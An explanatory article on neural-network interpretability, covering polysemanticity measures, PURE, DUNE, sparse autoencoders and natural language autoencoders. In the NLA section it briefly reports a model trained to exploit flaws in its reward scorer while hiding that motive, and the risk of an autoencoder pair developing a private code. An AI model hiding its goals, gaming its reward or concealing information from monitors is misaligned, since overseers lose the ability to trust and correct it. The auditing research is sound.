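The explanation of a single prediction can be false even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a unit labelled "lipstick" also responds to boars, and for a photograph of a boar it contributes 2 to a "wild boar" score of 10. The relevance score correctly attributes 20% of the total to the unit. But the statement "lipstick supplied 20% of the score" is false, because the photograph shows no lipstick and the unit responded to the boar.

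In an audit, this error would make the model appear to use a shortcut, recognising boars partly by cosmetics. The opposite error can also occur, when a unit's label names a valid concept but the unit also responds to something like a watermark. The audit would then pass a unit it should flag.

### Measuring polysemanticity

In their work on SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues introduced a measure of polysemanticity to use alongside a simpler one called clarity. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of all pairs of a unit's top crops. Low clarity can mean that the unit responds to two distinct concepts, or that it responds to one concept that looks different from image to image. To distinguish these cases, the second measure divides the crops into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each to get s₁ and s₂, and calculates

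polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂).

Suppose a unit has ten identical crops of lipstick and ten identical crops of boars, and the similarity between a lipstick crop and a boar crop is 0.2. The unit's clarity, which is the average similarity over all 190 pairs, is 0.58, and its polysemanticity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Another unit might have 20 crops of rough textures, with a similarity of 0.58 between every pair. Its clarity is also 0.58, but splitting the crops into any two equal groups gives a polysemanticity of only 0.07.

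Dreyer and colleagues compared their polysemanticity measure with the judgements of people recruited online. Participants saw the 20 crops that most activated a unit and said whether they had one theme, two, three or more, or none. In control questions, the crops came either from one clear unit or from a mixture of two. Dreyer and colleagues discarded the results of participants who did badly on these questions, leaving 85 of 108. Correlations between computed and human ratings were above 0.74 for polysemanticity and for the other measures, including clarity. The polysemanticity measure generally matched people's judgements of polysemanticity much better than the clarity measure did.

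Dreyer and colleagues then used their measures to compare networks and found that units in vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, were less clear than units in ResNets, which are convolutional. They suggest this is because ResNets replace negative numbers with zero, which makes it easier to link a high activation to one specific pattern, while transformers often use other nonlinear functions that make it easier to mix concepts. They also suggest that narrow networks such as ResNet-18 have too few units to keep concepts apart.

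The comparison with transformers has two weaknesses. The people in the polysemanticity study judged only ResNet units, so their agreement with the measure may not extend to transformers. Dreyer and colleagues also used a cruder method to crop the transformers' images, because CRP didn't yet work on those networks. Poor crops include more background, which could lower the measured clarity even if the units were equally clear.

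Their training experiments are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. Networks that had to tell many classes apart had more polysemantic units than networks that only had to tell animals from objects. Superposition predicts this, since the harder task requires more concepts. A penalty on activations made units less polysemantic in almost all cases. This seems to conflict with Lecomte and colleagues' finding that such penalties can preserve accidental pairings. Both could be true if the penalty stops concepts from spreading over many units but doesn't separate two concepts that already share a unit.

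### Comparing a unit with chance

Any set of images can be divided into clusters, so a measure needs a baseline. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, compare each unit with randomised data. They cluster the 50 image patches that most activate a unit into two to five groups and calculate three scores:

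- S measures how well separated the clusters are.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- D measures how clearly a text describes each cluster. It is the gap between the similarity of the best-matching text and that of the second best, averaged over clusters.

Each score is expressed as a number of standard deviations above its average on randomised data, then converted to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three values, so a unit at chance on all three gets 0.125. A unit whose scores are 3, 2 and 1 standard deviations above chance gets 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.61.

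In ResNet-50, the index separated units in late layers from the randomised baseline almost perfectly (an AUC of about 0.99), and units in the last block scored much higher than those in the block before. Gupta and Kumar also replaced the image patch that activated a unit most strongly. Replacements that matched one of the unit's clusters raised its activation more than several kinds of control patch did.

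These results show the clusters are real, but they are weaker evidence that the units are polysemantic. A unit that responds to all dogs could have a separate cluster for each of several breeds. The clusters would match class labels and have clear names, so Q and D would both be high even though the breeds are closely related. D doesn't require the clusters to have different names. Units in later layers respond to more specific objects, so their clusters may match class labels better whether or not the concepts are unrelated.

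The baseline for S is also flawed. Gupta and Kumar create it by rotating all the patch vectors together, which doesn't change the distances between them. The clusters therefore stay equally well separated, apart from random variation in the clustering algorithm, so the comparison can't show whether the separation is greater than chance.

### One word with two meanings

Measures for language models have a different problem, because the same word can have several meanings. A neuron that is active on both "river bank" and "savings bank" may look polysemantic when it simply responds to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much of the overlap between activations comes from a word's form and how much from its meaning. They used sentences containing 407 ambiguous words and compared the neurons' activations in four kinds of pair:

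| Pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (finance) |
| Same word, different meaning | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word, same meaning | "bank" (finance) and "lender" |
| Different word, different meaning | "bank" (finance) and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a share of the full range:

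R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same).

If the overlaps in the table were 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from top to bottom, R would be (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the later ones but never reached zero, so word form matters less as the model computes the meaning.

Shared word forms seem to inflate counts of polysemantic neurons only modestly. About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged by a standard measure shared a word form, but the dataset was chosen for its ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 lost their polysemantic status, and 10.4% did on average across layers. They describe the correction as conservative because it covers only the 50 neurons that respond most reliably to each word.

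Naming the word itself in the label solves this problem. The label "the word 'bank'" is correct for both sentences, while "financial institutions" is wrong for the one about a river. Learned features need the same care, since 18–36% of the sparse autoencoder features active on these words responded similarly to both meanings.

A measure can also count ordinary shared activity as polysemanticity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. For positive and negative film reviews, the two groups of neurons overlapped by more than 60%, which is more than the 30% expected by chance. But because all the texts are film reviews, a neuron that responds to words about films would count as polysemantic.

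### Several labels per unit

If a unit responds to several concepts, it can have a label for each. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for language models in three steps:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1% of the unit's activations.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a language model and divide the excerpts into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the activating words marked, and ask for a label.

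OpenAI's earlier project had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among others. PRISM gives every unit five labels, which should be similar if the unit is monosemantic. It therefore measures polysemanticity by the average similarity between a unit's labels, with low similarity indicating a polysemantic unit. The paper reports that this measure correlates highly with human ratings, but the ratings came from one co-author who looked at six units.

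To test the labels, the researchers adapted CoSy to text, using generated texts in place of generated pictures. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the AUC scores were:

| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM labels taken from other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's best labels scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from OpenAI's project. This comparison favours PRISM because its best label is chosen from five after seeing the scores. Even labels that belong to other units reach 0.65 when chosen this way, so 0.65 is the fairer baseline, and PRISM's higher score still shows that its labels contain real information. The average PRISM label was about as good as the single label, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was slightly worse than the single label from another method (0.52 compared with 0.55). The test also doesn't show whether the five labels together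 cover everything that activates the unit.

*NeuronScope* divides descriptions instead of excerpts. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the unit's top excerpts and splits them into separate conditions, such as "the symbol '#' in a code comment". An algorithm then groups similar conditions and picks one from each group as its label. GPT-4o revises each label for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts the unit's activations.

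In the layers tested, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had 4.5 to 5.5 labels on average, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had 2.2 to 2.5. These were the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most. Revising the labels improved the correlation between predicted and true activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama. The main comparison was with the same method without revision, so it shows that revising labels helps, but not that several labels are better than one.

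The number of labels can also overstate the number of unrelated concepts. One Llama neuron's labels, shortened here, were "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), "towns linked to notable institutions" and "any town or city", which describe one concept at three levels of detail. Another neuron's first explanations included words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of its six final labels did. Two of those six described almost the same thing, the start of a comment in computer code.

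Giving a unit several labels makes a catalogue of the whole model more accurate, but explaining a single prediction still requires choosing between them. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope includes a step for this. A label chosen because it matches the input will look plausible even when it is wrong. For example, if a photograph of an orca has a watermark across it, most people would choose "orca" for the ResNet-50 unit that responds to printed letters and orcas. But the unit might have responded to the lettering, and an explanation should expose that kind of shortcut. To identify which concept activated the unit, *PURE* looks at which units in the layer below activated it, since letters and orcas should reach it through different units.

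## Splitting or replacing polysemantic units

PURE takes the images that most activate a unit and calculates, for each image, how much every unit in the layer below contributed to that activation. This gives one list of numbers per image. PURE then clusters the lists with k-means, which requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. For the unit that responds to letters and orcas, the two kinds of image should form separate clusters, each with its own label.

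PURE leaves the network unchanged. Its clusters are only groups of examples, with no weights or activations of their own, so a researcher can't switch off the orca part of the unit and leave the letters part on. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) call such a split "virtual" and turn the clusters into working units.

### Splitting one unit by hand

DUNE stands for "disentangling units with no error". It has four steps:

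1. Run a probing dataset through the network and collect the places where the unit is most active. A place is one position in an activation map, or one token in a transformer.
2. For each place, multiply the activation of every earlier unit by its weight. Rescale the resulting list of contributions to length one, then cluster the lists. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, works out the number of clusters itself and leaves ambiguous cases out.
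3. Average the lists in each cluster, and use the averages to divide the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster.
4. Add the subunits' activations together to recover the original activation.

Suppose a unit responds to both letters and orcas, and takes its input from three earlier units that respond to thin strokes, fins and high contrast. Their activations are 3, 0 and 2 for a page of text, and 0, 2 and 2 for an orca.

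| | Strokes | Fins | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Contributions, page of text | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Contributions, orca | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Weight in the "letters" subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the "orca" subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

Rescaled to length one, the contributions are (0.95, 0, 0.32) for the text and (0, 0.95, 0.32) for the orca. DUNE assigns a weight entirely to one cluster's subunit if that cluster's entry is clearly larger than the other's. With a margin of 0.5, half of the larger entry must exceed the smaller one. The weight for "strokes" therefore goes entirely to the letters subunit, and the weight for "fins" to the orca subunit. The entries for "high contrast" are equal, so DUNE divides that weight evenly. With more clusters, several can share a weight. For each unit, DUNE looks for the margin that makes each subunit most active on its own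 cluster and least active on the others.

If the photograph of an orca with a watermark across it produces earlier activations of 1, 2 and 2, the original unit's activation is 2 + 6 + 2 = 10. The letters subunit has an activation of 2 + 1 = 3 and the orca subunit has 6 + 1 = 7, which also total 10. A local explanation can now attribute 30% of the unit's activation to lettering, without anyone having to pick the label that seems to suit the picture.

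That 30% is partly arbitrary because DUNE divides the shared weight evenly. Without the watermark, this alone would still give the letters subunit an activation of 1, so a weak activation is poor evidence that a subunit's concept is present. The method also assumes that different concepts arrive through different earlier units. If one earlier unit responded to both strokes and fins, dividing its weight could not separate the two.

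The subunits' activations add up to the original unit's activation only before the nonlinear step. For example, 5 and −3 add up to 2, but replacing negative numbers with zero first would give 5. Subunits therefore have to keep their negative activations, which are harder to describe in words than positive ones.

### How clear the subunits are

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, and compared it with several designs of sparse autoencoder (SAE). Most methods produced eight times as many units as the original layer. The table shows DUNE and three of the stronger SAEs:

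| Units | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.10 | 84.3% | 100% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.51 | 0.30 | 82.1% | 89% |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 81.3% | 85% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 0.57 | 0.32 | 82.9% | 90% |
| DUNE | 0.65 | 0.34 | 84.3% | 100% |

Coherence measures how similar a unit's top 100 images are to each other. Predictability is the correlation, on held-out images, between a unit's activation and a prediction based on the single concept that fits it best. The last two columns show how well the model performs when the new units replace its original activations.

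Any division of the weights that adds up to the original would get a perfect score for variance, even a random one, so that score is no evidence of a good split. The other columns are evidence that the clusters matter, because splitting each unit at random gave a coherence of only 0.36 and a predictability of 0.13. DUNE's predictability of 0.34 is only slightly higher than that of the SAEs and is still a low correlation, so one concept leaves most of a typical subunit's behaviour unexplained.

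The choice of original units also makes every method in the table look better than it is. These units are MLP outputs, which are weighted sums of 3,072 neurons, and Arora and colleagues had found such outputs to be a poor basis for circuits in language models. DUNE in effect sorts those neurons into groups for each output, so a comparison with the neurons themselves would show how much the sorting adds.

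Results varied between models. On ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, DUNE barely changed predictability (from 0.182 to 0.185), while the Matching Pursuit SAE reached 0.33. On Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, a judge had to spot the one passage in five that did not activate a given unit. The judge was right 20.8% of the time for DUNE's subunits, about the same as guessing, and 27.8% of the time for the BatchTopK SAE's units. When the researchers counted only activations above 75% of a unit's maximum, accuracy rose to 38.3% for DUNE and 42.6% for the SAE. This fits the invented example, in which a subunit's strong activations match its label but its weak ones may not.

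Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether the subunits affect the output as expected. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, whether a photograph contained an object such as a cake. They then set every subunit that supported the answer "yes" to zero and asked for a caption. The object disappeared from 69% of captions, and 56% of the other objects stayed. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.39, which was better than the best setting for the SAEs (0.32) or the original units (0.23). But the intervention was not very specific, because it also removed almost half of the other objects.

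DUNE works on linear layers and the simplest kind of convolution, but not yet on attention heads. It also splits every unit separately, so a concept that twenty units share can end up in the catalogue as twenty subunits with the same label. PURE and DUNE both separate concepts that share a unit, but neither gathers a concept that is spread over many units.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE does both, because it replaces a layer's units with a new set of directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns the layer's activations, h, into feature activations, z, and the decoder uses these to rebuild the layer's activations as ĥ:

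z = ReLU(W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂z.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature and normally has length one. According to Barez and colleagues, the standard training loss is

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

averaged over activations from a large set of inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is a penalty that grows with the total feature activation, so the loss is lowest when a few features account for each input.

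The layer from the previous section, which stores lipstick, wild boar and train in two units, shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose a photograph contains lipstick at a strength of 2, so the layer's activations are (1.73, 1). An SAE that has learned the three directions can rebuild these activations with lipstick at 2 and the others at 0, or with lipstick at 3, boar at 1 and train at 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 5λ for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards the first, which uses fewer directions.

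The penalty also shrinks the feature activations. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the lipstick feature's activation is 1.95, not 2, because a slightly smaller activation reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs, for example, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

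Training gives each feature a direction and a rule for when it is active, but no label. Researchers label a feature the same way they label a neuron, usually from the inputs that activate it most. The label can therefore have the same faults as a neuron's label, even if the feature responds to only one concept.

### Faults in the learned features

The features never rebuild a layer perfectly, so part of every explanation has no label. If a class has the weights w, the SAE splits its score into

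w · h = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + w · (h − ĥ),

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the features' directions. The last term comes from the reconstruction error. An SAE that recovers 90% of the variance can still leave much more than 10% of one score unexplained, because the error on that input may point along w. If the score is 10 and the features contribute 6, the other 4 has no label. In attribution graphs, this share appears as error nodes. In a global catalogue it doesn't appear at all.

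The caption experiment shows that the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the output. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced LLaVA-OneVision's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and changed no features, the target object disappeared from between 2% and 9% of captions, depending on the SAE. With the original activations, it disappeared from 1%.

The concepts in the catalogue depend on the size of the SAE, because one feature in a smaller SAE often becomes several in a larger one. This feature splitting can help, for example when a feature for "bank" splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", but it can also produce features for particular words that carry little information about meaning. The number of concepts in a global explanation is therefore partly the researcher's choice. A local explanation of the same prediction may contain one broad concept with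 a small SAE and several narrow ones with a large SAE. Both can be correct, but they are hard to compare, and a contribution spread over ten narrow features can drop out of a list of the top five.

Absorption is more serious because it makes a plausible label wrong on particular inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead. The training loss explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever else the layer represents about the word "short". If the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the layer's activations are s + t. Two separate features can reconstruct this with activations of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along s + t needs an activation of only √2, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions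 are equally good, so the loss is lower if the general feature stays inactive.

The catalogue then has an entry for "starts with S" whose top examples all look right, but nobody has listed its exceptions. A local explanation of how the model handled "short" would omit the first letter, even if the model had used it. Researchers can find such cases by training a linear classifier for the concept and looking for inputs where the classifier responds strongly but the feature does not.

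Some features don't help explain either the whole model or single predictions. In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10% and 50% of the features may almost never activate. Others duplicate one another, which splits a concept's contribution across features with the same label.

The features can also change when researchers train the same SAE again from different random starting values. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary greatly. Bağcı and colleagues measured stability by pairing the features from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs:

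| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.13 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.51 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.59 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.81 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.87 |
| DUNE | 0.92 |

The standard SAE recovered only 48% of the variance in this experiment, so bad settings may account for part of its low score. The Archetypal design is meant specifically to improve stability. DUNE's figure is not quite comparable with the others, because DUNE has no random starting values. Its three runs repeated the same calculation on the same data and differed only because of small numerical variations in the clustering. None of these figures measures how much the units would change with a different probing dataset.

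Because SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features, an SAE's catalogue is one possible description of the layer, not a list of parts that anyone would find. Two teams could explain the same prediction with different features without either making a mistake. Rare concepts, which an auditor may care about most, are the least likely to recur across runs. Combining several runs helps, but takes several times as much compute.

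### Writing a description of each activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without a fixed set of units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives all the activations of one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor reads only this text and predicts the activations. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, train the pair to minimise

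L = average of |h − AR(text)|²,

where h is the list of true activations, rescaled to length one, and AR(text) is the reconstructor's prediction. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − L/V. V is the error from always predicting the average activations. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Before this stage, both models train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each token. This initial training gives a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

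The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the practice stage produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the final versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

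### Evidence that the descriptions are accurate

Some of the best evidence comes from editing a description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete, whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and mostly used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

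In another experiment, the instructions stated a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, but Opus 4.6 usually answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not contain the resulting answer.

Descriptions also led the researchers to a cause they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

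In a harder test, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs, 2026), an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With NLAs and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools, including SAEs. The SAEs had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

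The NLA may not have derived this motive from the activations, because it started as a copy of the trained model and its own weights contained the same knowledge. However, when NLAs were trained on a later layer, their descriptions covered particular habits but not the motive, which suggests that the descriptions depend on more than the knowledge in the verbalizer's weights.

The more routine tests are less informative. Descriptions got better during training at revealing facts the researchers already knew, but on one classification task they improved only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all of these tasks. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 work in which tools that read activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone.

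### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. The description for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The description for a text about Korean historical records mentioned a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that was not in the text. False statements were about as common at the end of training as at the start.

False statements may persist because they can still reduce the training loss. For example, a wrong title from the right dynasty still leads the reconstructor towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted single statements, deleting true ones harmed reconstruction most, followed by false but related ones, then unrelated ones. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. These are useful rules of thumb,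 but the differences were too noisy to settle whether any one statement is true.

The researchers measured errors only for statements about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. Statements about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is a large model, so it could also infer something that the activations do not contain. This is less of a risk with an SAE feature, because its activation is a simple function of the layer's activations.

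### Local descriptions without a catalogue

An NLA suits explaining single predictions because it describes the activations for a given input. It doesn't rely on top examples, so it avoids applying a label based on strong activations to a moderate one. It can also describe a combination that no feature in a catalogue represents, such as a user who writes in English but seems to be Russian.

However, the description shows what a layer contains, not what caused the output, and it gives no weight or relevance score for each concept. To find out whether a concept mattered, the researcher has to edit the text and steer the model, or use another method. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator's answer of 492 and correctly reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, but researchers needed an attribution graph built from SAE features to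 show that this earlier result had outweighed the calculator's.

The output also varies every time because the verbalizer samples its words. "The user is a native Russian speaker" and "Russian-language context" may refer to the same thing, but no shared unit connects them. Researchers can search thousands of descriptions for a word, as they did for five conversations in the study of language switching. This gives a rough summary of those conversations, but not a list of units that someone could label once, test on new inputs, switch off, and reuse to explain another prediction.

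### Exactness, stability, coverage and cost

| | DUNE | SAEs | NLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Same output as the original model | 85–90% of variance for the stronger designs on DINOv2 | 60–80% of variance on Claude models |
| Stability | 0.92 on identical data | Often under half of features recur | New wording each time; themes recur more than details |
| Coverage | All of a linear layer, but concepts only from strong activations | Whatever the features rebuild; the rest has no label | Whatever fits in about 500 tokens |
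| Cost | 26–30 hours on one graphics processor for one layer | A training run per layer, then cheap to use | Two language models to train, then a page of text per activation |

The variance figures come from different models, so they show the size of the loss but can't support a ranking. DUNE's exactness and the NLA's breadth also suit different purposes. DUNE guarantees that its sum leaves nothing out, although some of its subunits may have no clear meaning. An NLA's text is easy to read, but nobody can say exactly which part of the activations it omits.

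The amount of computation these methods need differs most once they are trained. Processing a batch of images took 374 milliseconds with the original DINOv2, about 410 with most of the SAEs and 436 with DUNE. An NLA writes up to 500 tokens for every token it describes, which makes it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a conversation. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. It may be most practical to use an NLA to form a hypothesis about a few tokens, then test it with units that have fixed definitions.

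### What laboratories said about SAEs

Laboratories still used SAEs in 2026, but a complete catalogue of features had become less of a priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. SAEs can also be used for this work.

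Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes SAEs as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, but with two practical problems. Even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary features mostly concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were less useful than ordinary features for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74% compared with 95%), since averaging removes information about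 specific words. The October issue covers a different tool, an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses a single linear map to read out concepts from a layer.

Some researchers doubt that units need this kind of repair. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. The low scores of DINOv2's original units do not refute it, because those units are MLP outputs and the hypothesis concerns neurons. Scoring the 3,072 neurons that feed into them in the same way would test it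 directly.
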